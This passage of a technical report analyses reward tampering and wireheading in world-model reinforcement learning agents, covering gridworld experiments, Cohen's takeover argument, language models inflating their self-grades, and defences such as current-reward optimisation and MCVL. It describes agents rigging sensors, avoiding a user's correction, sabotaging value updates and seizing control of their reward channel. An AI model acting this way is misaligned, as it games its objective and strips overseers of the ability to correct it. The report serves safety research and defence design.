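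The critic then learns to value the tampered state, and the actor learns to reach it. If one knock keeps the counter at 1 forever, that state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, even if the robot never fetches anything. DreamerV3's reward predictor could learn to predict this reward only if its latent state contained some trace of the tampering. That trace could exist even if the counter never appears on camera, because the latent state also carries a memory of past actions, and a memory of the knock would be enough.

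### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, built a small gridworld in which the reward function is itself something the agent can reach. The grid contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and the agent moves objects by pushing them. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step t the agent receives

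Rₜ = Θ_diamond,ₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,ₜ × (rocks in the goal area)

The two parameters Θ are also tiles on the grid. Stepping on one switches its value between −1 and +1. Visiting another tile, which represents the user, sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values start out swapped, so the agent earns reward for rocks until it visits the user.

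The agent can therefore interfere in two ways: by walking around the user to avoid the correction, or by stepping on the parameter tiles. The formula gives the reward per step for three ways of behaving, once the objects are in place:

| Behaviour | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Reward received | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, gather the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
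| Avoid the user, gather the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, set both to +1, gather everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent will set both parameters to 1 and collect both rocks and diamonds. Their standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, whatever reward function produces them. Setting both parameters to 1 takes only one extra step in this grid, onto the diamond parameter, because the rock parameter is already 1.

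A DreamerV3 agent with plenty of experience of these tiles should behave much like the standard agent. Its reward predictor would correctly learn that three objects in the goal area give 3 when both tiles read +1. Nothing in the training data marks the parameter tiles as part of the reward function. To the agent, stepping on one is an action that makes later rewards larger, like picking up a key that opens a door. Everitt and colleagues argue formally that the states, actions and rewards alone can't determine whether an agent is tampering. The answer also depends on which part of the environment people regard as the reward function and how they expected the agent to behave.

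The result concerns incentives, so it holds only for an agent able to find and use the tiles. It also fails if the reward function already gives the maximum reward everywhere, because changing it then gains nothing. In most games used to test world-model agents, the reward comes from program code that moves in the game normally can't change, but bugs can make this possible. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves exploits a bug to run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable enough agent could use to set its own score.

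### Deceiving a reward function that still works

An agent can also change the information that reaches its reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering. Their examples include a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The extreme case is the delusion box, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. An agent builds a device around itself and its reward function that gives it complete control over what the function observes. The function may still be exactly as its designers wrote it, but it would return the maximum reward for false observations.

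In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a certain tile adds a fake diamond that moves with the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

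The two kinds of tampering leave different traces. An engineer can detect that the agent has changed the reward function by comparing its code with a saved copy. Input tampering leaves the code intact but changes the relation between the world and the camera. Nobody can test that relation by typing in an example input, as they could with the function.

The incentive for input tampering is weaker if the agent and the reward function share a camera, because an agent that covers the lens also blinds itself. The incentive is stronger if they have separate sensors. DreamerV3 falls in the second group because it receives images and rewards separately. If a sensor issued its rewards, the agent could cover that sensor and still see where it was going.

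DreamerV3's latent state could also remain accurate while the reward function gave a false reward. If a fake diamond appeared before the reward sensor, the agent's memory might still hold the real diamond's position. A predictor that had learned to respond to real diamonds would then predict 0 while the reward signal was 1, and training would treat the correct prediction as an error.

### The argument that advanced agents will test the difference

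So far the agent has come across tampering by chance. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for it. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in The Decoder, using an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that reward equals the number on the box and that reward equals the number the camera sees.

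The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by placing a piece of paper with a different number between them. The reward will match the paper, so the agent has reason to maximise what the camera sees and to make sure that nothing ever interrupts it. More energy can always reduce the remaining risk a little further, whether from asteroids or from people, so the agent ends up competing with humanity for resources.

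In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the hypothesis that its designers prefer.
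4. Experiments are cheap.
5. With enough kinds of action available, some way of securing control over the reward probably exists, even if that means taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable opponent, such as humanity, in a contest that it can win.

The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it earns 0.7 per step honestly and considers the two hypotheses equally likely. A test takes ten steps without reward, so the agent gives up 7 in reward. If the camera turns out to be what counts, the agent can collect 1 per step from then on. An agent that cares equally about the next 333 steps gains 48 on average from the knowledge, so it should run the test. An agent that cares about only 20 steps gains 1.5, which is less than it gives up. Cohen therefore regards short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem, though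 he is unsure how much foresight would be safe.

The third assumption fails for narrow agents. Cohen's example is a chess program, for which "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that checks whether a win has occurred. The same is probably true of DreamerV3 in Minecraft. For an agent that already has to understand cameras, computers and people to do its work, the second kind of hypothesis would be only slightly more complicated.

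Engineers might try to rule out the camera hypothesis by covering the lens during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button, which also fits the marked examples. Relabelling tampered steps in a replay buffer has the same problem. Cohen still thinks that enough marked examples might make the unwanted hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and he would like someone to study this.

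Cohen expects large-scale interference only from agents able to win the contest, because an agent that interfered with its camera but couldn't stop people from switching it off would lose its future reward. His argument therefore doesn't predict a gradual rise in visible tampering. This makes the argument hard to test on existing systems, and it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the last two assumptions, which concern power and have little to do with reward predictors.

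### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that violates the second assumption. The agent holds many models of the world, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected return across those models is highest. It is likely to let a mentor, who may be a person, choose the action if it estimates that the mentor could do much better, or if every option looks worthless in the worst case.

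Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the box hypothesis 0.2. Honest work earns 0.7 per step under both. Covering the lens with a paper marked 1 earns 1 under the camera hypothesis but 0.1 under the box hypothesis, because the agent has neglected its work. An ordinary agent compares the average rewards, 0.82 for covering the lens and 0.7 for honest work, and covers the lens. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 keeps both hypotheses, compares the worst cases, 0.1 for covering the lens and 0.7 for honest work, and works honestly. If the camera hypothesis had a probability of 0.97, however, it would exceed β on its own, so the pessimistic agent would drop the box hypothesis and cover the lens.

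Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before, within a chosen class of computational complexity, including events that the designers never thought to describe. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the initial probability the agent gives to a particular imaginary world. That world is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. While this possibility remains among the models that the agent considers, causing the event looks worthless. If w_E is 0.01, a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee at all, and it takes a β of 0.9999 to reach 99 per cent. The agent must be extremely pessimistic to be safe against events that it initially considers unlikely to matter.

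Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. But the agent is an idealisation that can be computed only with a very simple set of world models. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that he saw promise in RAMBO, a practical method in which a policy is trained to maximise predicted reward while the world model is trained to lower it, as far as the recorded data allow.

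Penalizing disagreement among TD-MPC2's critics is a form of pessimism that takes less compute, but it would offer little protection once the agent had experience of tampering. Critics that have all trained on the same high rewards from tampering will all assign it a high value, so the penalty will be small.

### The case that agents will not seek reward

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner disputes the premise that a trained agent seeks reward. During training, reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to make some of the agent's behaviours more likely and others less likely. The resulting agent may care about whatever that process happened to instil. Cohen's interviewer put the idea to him with an analogy. If someone breeds only the best-behaved dog from each litter, the descendants behave well without learning that anyone was selecting them.

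Cohen answered with the example of an agent that faces a long series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to discover during play what counts as success in each game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Such an agent can interfere with that observation. He also doubts that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to collect it.

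Critics of Cohen's argument reply that an agent can learn how reward works without adopting it as a goal. A monk may understand that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and refuse them because that pleasure would change what he cares about. A keen player may pursue a high score but have no interest in points gained by cheating. These replies show that Cohen's conclusion doesn't follow from intelligence alone. It also depends on whether the agent is designed to treat each new reward as information about what it should pursue.

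Wireheading needs a separate answer for world-model agents, because they contain a part that predicts reward and use its predictions to choose or train behaviour. Byrnes offers one in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He divides the system into an agent that acts on desires and a separate process, which he calls a demon, that edits them. The desires correspond to the reward predictor and the critic, and they are about things in the agent's world model, such as diamonds. The editing process corresponds to the learning algorithm. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the process changes the desires to reduce the gap. The process has no understanding of the world, so it follows crude rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

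The system as a whole may be a reward maximiser, but its planner chooses plans according to what the agent currently values. Before any tampering, the toy predictor puts all its weight on the diamond. Even if the world model perfectly predicts that a knock will make the counter read 1, the plan scores 0 because no diamond arrives. The agent therefore has no reason to choose wireheading, even though it can foresee it.

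Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward with other things equal, from a strong one, in which reward is all the agent cares about. He thinks that nearly all people have the weak kind at most. His essay gives reasons why an artificial agent might also develop no more than that:

- Credit may go mainly to events that come slightly before an unexpected reward, and the signal itself arrives too late.
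- A desire that already predicts the reward leaves no error to correct, so it keeps its place. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". A child learns that sweets are good, and later discovery of the brain signals involved doesn't make those signals attractive.
- Learning may favour some kinds of explanation over others, perhaps simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas. Depending on the agent, this could help or hurt.

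The first row of the toy predictor's table shows finders keepers. As long as the diamond accounts for every reward, the counter gains no weight, however well the agent understands the counter.

### How exploration and learning remove the protection

An agent with this protection avoids wireheading because its reward predictor is wrong about tampering. It predicts 0 for a knock that would produce 1. Anything that makes the predictor more accurate about the signal therefore weakens the protection.

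Exploration is the most direct way for an agent to discover how to tamper with its reward. DreamerV3's actor receives a bonus for randomness, and Plan2Explore seeks situations that its model can't yet predict. If tampering takes a single odd action that an agent tries once in 10,000 steps, it will happen about 100 times in a million steps. If it instead takes ten particular actions in a row, each with a one in ten chance, a million attempts have only about a one in 10,000 chance of success. An agent's ignorance is therefore reasonable protection against elaborate tampering but poor protection against simple tampering.

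After an agent tampers with its reward signal, the tampered steps stay in the replay buffer, where the reward predictor and the critic train on them repeatedly. Neither DreamerV3 nor TD-MPC2 has a way to detect that a reward came from tampering.

An agent might also learn about tampering without doing it. Cohen points out that a modern algorithm can train a policy on imagined situations. In a Dreamer agent, however, the learned reward predictor scores those situations. If it still responds only to diamonds, training in imagination will teach the actor that knocking the counter brings no reward, which strengthens the protection. The risk comes from a predictor that generalises well enough to predict how tampering would change the signal before the agent has ever touched it, and engineers usually count that kind of generalisation as an improvement.

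Stopping the updates would preserve the original desires. Dreamer 4, with its frozen reward predictor, can't learn to value tampering unless its recordings already contain some, but the predictor's ordinary errors also remain. Byrnes suggests the narrower measure of finding the reward signal in the agent's world model and fixing its desirability at neutral. In the toy predictor, that means holding the counter's weight at 0. The tampered steps would still produce errors, though, and training would assign the credit to anything else present at the time, such as the sight of the robot's arm beside the counter.

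An agent that plans far enough ahead could protect its own desires by avoiding tampering that would lead to an unwanted update. The same reasoning applies to updates that its engineers want, so an agent can have a reason to seize the reward channel even if it is indifferent to reward. Turner's essay includes a remark by the researcher Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of its reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Byrnes likewise expects his desire-driven agent to sabotage the editing process by default, unless it has come to want that process to continue.

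### What has been demonstrated

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised reinforcement learning agents, includes a gridworld with a wireheading tile. An agent that visits the tile can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. With γ = 0.997, it would be worth walking for about 12,000 steps without reward to reach the tile, even if the alternative were a reward of 1 at every step. That number is far outside the range that DreamerV3 can represent, but the tile would still be worth far more than anything else. The demo illustrates the incentive clearly, but it gives little evidence of how often an agent would find such an opportunity in an environment not designed around it.

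Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether learning agents wirehead when they have the opportunity. Their agents were two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Unlike the world-model agents discussed here, these had no separate world model, reward predictor or critic, and the learning algorithm compared each reward only with a running average of earlier ones. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles over 500 rounds of training.

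In one condition the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In a second it also graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. A control condition had no self-grading. In the first condition, the reward for Llama's summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

Self-assigned grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Overconfidence therefore accounts for more than half of the gap, and control over the reward for about 0.37. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, where right and wrong answers are clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

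These models did not have to discover how to inflate grades, because a high grade was an ordinary output available in every round, and training reinforced it whenever it happened. This fits Turner's account as well as Cohen's, because repeated reinforcement would produce inflated grades even in a model that never represented reward or planned to obtain it. The result supports the concern about exploration and continued updating, but it does not show whether an agent would seek out tampering that it had only foreseen.

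A 2017 robot experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues comes closer to the agents in this report, because it trained a reward predictor on people's judgements of video clips. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Africa and Ting class this as reward hacking, a broader category that includes any exploitation of a flawed reward. It also resembles input tampering, since the robot changed what the evaluators could see.

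None of these demonstrations used a Dreamer-type agent, and Everitt and colleagues derived their standard agent's behaviour without training one. They did publish code for the rocks-and-diamonds grid, so researchers could train DreamerV3 on it and query the reward predictor about altered parameter tiles before the agent first steps on one and after each visit. This would measure how much protection an untampered predictor gives and how many tampered steps it takes to lose that protection.

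## Judging imagined futures by the agent's current values

A reward predictor that has never seen tampering keeps an agent from tampering only while it underestimates the reward from doing so. Current-reward-function optimization is meant to prevent tampering even after the agent has learned exactly how much reward it would bring. The agent scores every imagined future with its current reward function, even if that function would later change.

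### What changes in the objective

At step k, a standard agent chooses its actions to maximise the rewards it expects to receive:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), for t from k + 1 to the final step

Here Sₜ is the state at step t, and Θₜ stands for the parameters of the reward function at that step. An agent that optimises its current reward function maximises a slightly different sum:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), for t from k + 1 to the final step

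Only the subscript of Θ differs. The sum no longer includes future parameters, and the agent can't influence Θₖ, because its value is already set when the agent chooses.

The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld makes the effect easy to see. Its reward function starts out wrong, at +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for the diamond. Scoring the same three behaviours by that starting function changes their order:

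| Behaviour | Reward received per step | Score by the starting function |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user, gather the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid the user, set both parameters to +1, gather everything | 3 | 1 |

Tampering now scores less than just gathering rocks, because the diamond lowers its score. But the wrong behaviour still scores highest. The new objective removes the motive to rewrite the reward function for a higher reward, but it doesn't correct the function.

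### Where the idea came from

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can even replace its utility function, the measure of success it maximises, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the tampering problem, and credit him with solving it by scoring simulated futures with the current function.

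Schmidhuber's rule protects the utility function but doesn't prevent wireheading. His standard example of a utility function is the expected sum of reward inputs. He remarks that if a machine can maximise reward by repeating one pleasure-giving action forever, it may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. Doing so wouldn't change its utility function, which was always defined in terms of the reward signal.

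In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring analysed agents that choose their next program by the value their current program assigns to it. In a separate paper that year, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that keeps a pool of possible utility functions and learns from experience which to weight most heavily.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes an agent that first learns a model of its environment, then computes utility from that model instead of directly from the signal. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and a film of happy dogs would not reassure him because he knows it isn't about them.

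One of Hibbard's two worked examples has a true-or-false variable that can change only on every fourth step. The agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the variable correctly. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it replaces its observations with ones it controls, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. It therefore has a reason to keep its observations accurate, unless the environment is fully predictable and the agent has already learned it.

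The approach also requires designers to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned its world model. Hibbard's example is the health of a particular person. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent has no goal to pursue.

Hibbard also proved that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if its discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof covers any utility function, so such an agent would also keep a mistaken one.

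### Whether the agent plans for its own change of goal

An agent that always uses its current reward function may pursue different goals at different times. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them back out to make room for the diamond. Decision theorists call this time-inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling it, which lead to opposite results in the gridworld.

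A time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent takes into account that its goal will change later. It works backwards from the final step, computing what it would do under each reward function it might have by then. It predicts that after visiting the user it would gather the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1, so it walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. This preserves its faulty reward function, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would tend to do.

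A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions. It imagines walking past the user and still gathering rocks afterward, for a score of 2 per step. A detour around the user would also earn 2 per step, but would take longer to reach the rocks. Because the agent doesn't account for the user changing its function, it takes the direct route across the user's tile, and the user corrects the function. At the next step, the agent plans with the corrected function and gathers the diamond.

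Because of this indifference, a TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to visit a user standing a few steps off its route and would keep gathering rocks. It would also have no reason to step around a parameter tile on the direct route. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the designs depends on the circumstances, since a TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, while a TI-ignoring one lets people change it.

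Engineers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. SARSA updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses whichever next action currently looks best. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA are naturally TI-considering and that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring.

### Three assumptions

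These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function, each of which can fail.

- **Private.** The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it. An agent might then rewrite its own goals to convince a partner that it is inclined to cooperate.
- **Uninformative.** The reward function carries no information about what will happen in the environment. This fails if a change to it provokes a telling response. A TI-considering agent might alter its function just to learn something from the user's reaction.
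- **State-based.** The reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the reward function says at the time. This fails if the function scores its own parameters. A function that gave a point whenever the rock tile read +1 would give the agent a reason to set that tile, even when judged by its current function.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a failure closely related to the last one, in which a utility function directly assigns high utility to self-delusion because it scores the state of the agent's sensors along with the rest of the world.

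If all three hold, the only motive a TI-considering agent can have towards its reward function is to preserve it. For a TI-ignoring agent, privacy and a state-based reward function are enough to remove any motive to influence the function.

Neither design stops an agent from feeding false inputs to an intact reward function. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards, which the function computes from the agent's internal estimate of the world instead of its camera input. However, the way the model encodes those estimates may change. One version might write 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Dreamer agents have the same weakness, since their reward predictors read a latent state whose meaning can shift during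 training.

### Is a Dreamer agent one of these?

DreamerV3 resembles a TI-ignoring agent. During imagination training, its current reward predictor scores every imagined state, and no imagined trajectory includes later updates to the predictor, critic or actor. What follows is inferred from the published algorithms, since no experiment appears to have tested it.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that an agent can most easily score futures by its current reward function if it has access to that function's parameters. DreamerV3 doesn't have this access and instead fits a predictor to the rewards it has received, which depended on whatever parameters applied at the time.

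Suppose DreamerV3 has trained extensively in the gridworld with the parameter tiles in view. An accurate reward predictor will have learned to multiply each tile's reading by the number of objects in the goal area. Given an imagined state in which both tiles read +1 and all three objects are in place, it predicts 3. The predictor stays fixed throughout the imagined trajectory, but the parameters are now part of its input state. The agent therefore maximises the standard sum, with Θₜ, and the state-based assumption fails.

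Early in training, the same agent would behave differently. If the tiles had always had their starting values, nothing would have taught the predictor to use them. It would score the tampered state at 1 and the two rocks alone at 2, as the starting function does. A Dreamer agent may thus begin close to a current-reward agent and become a standard one as its predictor improves.

The agent's response to correction could change in the same way. At first it would walk past the user, because its imagined futures would not include lower reward after a visit. After many episodes, its reward predictor and world model would together predict a reward of 1 per step after visiting the user and 2 per step after avoiding the user. The actor would learn to avoid the user without ever representing a change in its own goals.

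To make TD-MPC2 a current-reward agent, engineers would have to relabel its stored rewards with the current reward function. Otherwise, tampered rewards would still reach the planner through the critic. DreamerV3's critic is trained partly on replayed rewards, which would also need relabeling.

Dreamer 4 comes closer to judging imagined futures by the agent's current values, because its value head learns only from the predictions of a frozen reward predictor, which amounts to optimising the initial reward function. The written rules that Tamassia and colleagues attached to DreamerV3 come closer still, because their parameters are constants in the program. An imagined change to a tile could not alter these parameters, though a rule could still give the wrong result if a network supplied it with incorrect facts.

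### Learning the goal without steering the answer

Some designs let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. Uninfluenceable learning treats the reward function as an unknown that the agent must learn, and designs the learning process so that the agent's actions can't change the answer it expects to reach.

In the version called direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward function that the user intends, and treats everything the user does as evidence about it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants rocks and a 40 per cent chance that the user wants diamonds. Gathering rocks has an expected score of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 per step. Asking first and then doing the right thing has an expected score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the agent goes to the user as soon as it can.

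A counterfactual agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function. In the gridworld, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward function to reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

Both designs leave the agent with a motive to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force. A direct learner also depends on its designers' model of how the user's behaviour reflects their wishes. If that model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

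Value reinforcement learning, proposed by Everitt and Hutter, keeps an ordinary reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. This does not by itself stop an agent from manufacturing the evidence. In their example, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1, with a neutral position worth 0 in either case. If it plans to lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read 1, the only utility function that fits the reading is the one in which losing is worth +1, so it scores the plan at 1.

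Everitt and Hutter block this by comparing the probability the agent assigns to observing a given reward in a state with the probability implied by its beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take only actions for which the two agree. With the rigged sensor, the first probability of a reward of 1 is 1 and the second is one-third, so the agent can't choose that plan. Among the remaining options, it scores losing at −1/3 and the neutral position at 0, so it avoids losing.

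In a toy model with 20 states, the standard agent always chose a state with a rigged sensor and the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule permitted the constrained agent only actions that led to states with an accurate sensor. The theory covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, so it doesn't yet apply to agents that plan over many steps.

### A gate on what the agent learns

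These proposals had little practical testing in deep reinforcement learning until *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) built one into standard algorithms. Its method, MCVL, checks each new experience before it enters the replay buffer. The method combines a learned reward model and a critic as TD-MPC2 does when it scores a plan, adding the predicted rewards for n steps to the critic's discounted estimate of what follows.

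When the agent receives a reward that differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set threshold, MCVL runs this procedure:

1. It makes two copies of the agent's networks. One copy trains for a fixed number of updates on the existing replay buffer, and the other trains for the same number with the suspect experience included.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the reward model and critic as they are now.
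3. If the policy trained with the suspect experience scores at least as well as the other, the experience enters the buffer. Otherwise MCVL discards it and resets the environment.

The comparison uses the agent's current values to judge the behaviour that the suspect experience would teach, and ignores the reward that the experience brought. A surprisingly good reward for a better way of doing the task passes the check, because the resulting behaviour also scores better under the current values.

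Both training branches are necessary. An early version compared the policy trained on the new experience with the agent's current policy, and the trained copy sometimes won just because it had trained for longer. The branches also have to be long. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after each single update, the method failed because the critic and reward model had already learned to favour the new behaviour by the time the policy changed. Replacing suspect rewards with a penalty worked less well than discarding the experience, because the penalties taught the copies to avoid tampering during the forecast, which then no longer showed what the experience would have led to.

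Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and on three simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator:

| Task | Intended goal | Source of unintended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | A cell that pays +5 but leads the agent to push the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cell carries no penalty when the supervisor is away |
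| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Gather diamonds, not rocks | A switch that makes each rock pay +10 |
| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | A hidden button that pays +50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | A sensor fault that pays for hard impacts at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A sensor fault that pays for a low front end at speed |

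The experiments used ten random seeds per task to compare MCVL with the algorithm it was built on (DDQN in the gridworlds, TD3 on the robots), an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, and a policy that stopped learning after its initial training. DDQN and TD3 learned to exploit the unintended rewards. MCVL never saw the true reward but performed about as well as the Oracle on all seven tasks, with a slightly lower average on HalfCheetah that was within the margin of error. The policy that had stopped learning did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL's success there did not come from stopping learning.

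In a version of Box Moving where collecting the +5 didn't interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepted every experience and learned the best policy, so it can distinguish some harmless bonuses from harmful ones.

A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training, removed the check, and let the policy and critic keep learning from the frozen model's predictions. The resulting agent matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection seems to come from having a sound reward model before the agent encounters an opportunity to tamper. This is encouraging for designs like Dreamer 4 that freeze their predictors.

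The frozen model failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs ended below the worst Oracle run. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, so the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while real performance collapsed. The frozen-model agent also fell short of the Oracle in Tomato Watering, but it can't be compared fairly with MCVL there, because MCVL's check relied on a world model unaffected by the bucket and the frozen-model agent had no check.

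### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the evaluator's estimate of each forecast policy's return is within ε of the true return under the intended reward. Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL then rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts every one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

For example, let ε be 1, and let the true return be 10 without the experience and 7 with it. The evaluator's estimate must be at least 9 without the experience and at most 8 with it, so MCVL rejects the experience. If the true return with the experience were 9, the two estimates could be equal, and MCVL might accept a small loss. The guarantee applies to one comparison at a time, so it doesn't rule out many small losses in a row.

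The evaluator's error also has a bound:

ε ≤ ε_R × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic. With the gridworld settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the reward model's error counts about 15.7 times and the critic's about 0.21 times. An error of 0.1 per step in the reward model alone could make 2ε about 3.1, when the largest possible return is 20. The critic matters much less here than in TD-MPC2, which looks only three steps ahead. In practice the two policies' errors may partly cancel, because the same evaluator scores both from the same starting states.

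The proof assumes that the evaluator is already close to the intended goal, and the experiments had to be set up to make this true. MCVL needs initial data that contain no tampering. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected these data in versions where tampering was impossible. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they almost never triggered the unintended reward. In Box Moving, 300 training steps on clean data prevented tampering in every run, but without any such steps MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm. MCVL also detected tampering less reliably when the test environment looked different from the initial one, even if the only change was ten supervisors on screen instead of one.

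Most of the experiments also scored the forecast policies in the true environment. In Box Moving, a model learned from 50 episodes of random play worked equally well. Tomato Watering required a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes after the agent reached the bucket. A Dreamer agent would have to learn such a model from its own images. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is possible if the false observations can later stop, since tracking what is really there then helps a model predict future images.

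The checks also take a lot of computation. At the default gridworld settings, each takes 10,000 extra network updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Checking only surprising rewards kept total training time to 1.8 times the usual on Reacher, 3.0 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah. Resetting the environment after each rejection is easy in a simulator but may be impossible for a robot that has broken something.

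### When protection blocks correction

MCVL rejects experiences that would teach behaviour the current evaluator scores poorly, so it can also reject a legitimate correction. Suppose engineers initially trained MCVL with a reward function that wrongly favoured rocks, and the user then corrected the function. The agent would receive +1 for a diamond where its reward model predicted −1, and the mismatch would trigger a check. The copy trained with the new experience might learn to gather diamonds, which the old evaluator scores at −1 per step, while the other copy kept gathering rocks, which score 2. MCVL would then discard the correction.

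Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. They also note that if the initial rewards are flawed, as in a boat-racing game that rewards collecting boosts, the reward model will learn the flaw, and policies that exploit it will pass the check.

The engineers could still get around this check, because MCVL filters data and doesn't plan how to keep its values. They could switch the check off, or refit the reward model on corrected labels and let the critic learn from it. A capable TI-considering planner would be harder to correct, since it would act to prevent the change, as the gridworld agent does when it walks around the user. Everitt and Hutter describe an extreme case in which an agent that maximises its latest estimate of the utility function removes its own ability to learn, so that its later selves pursue the same estimate.

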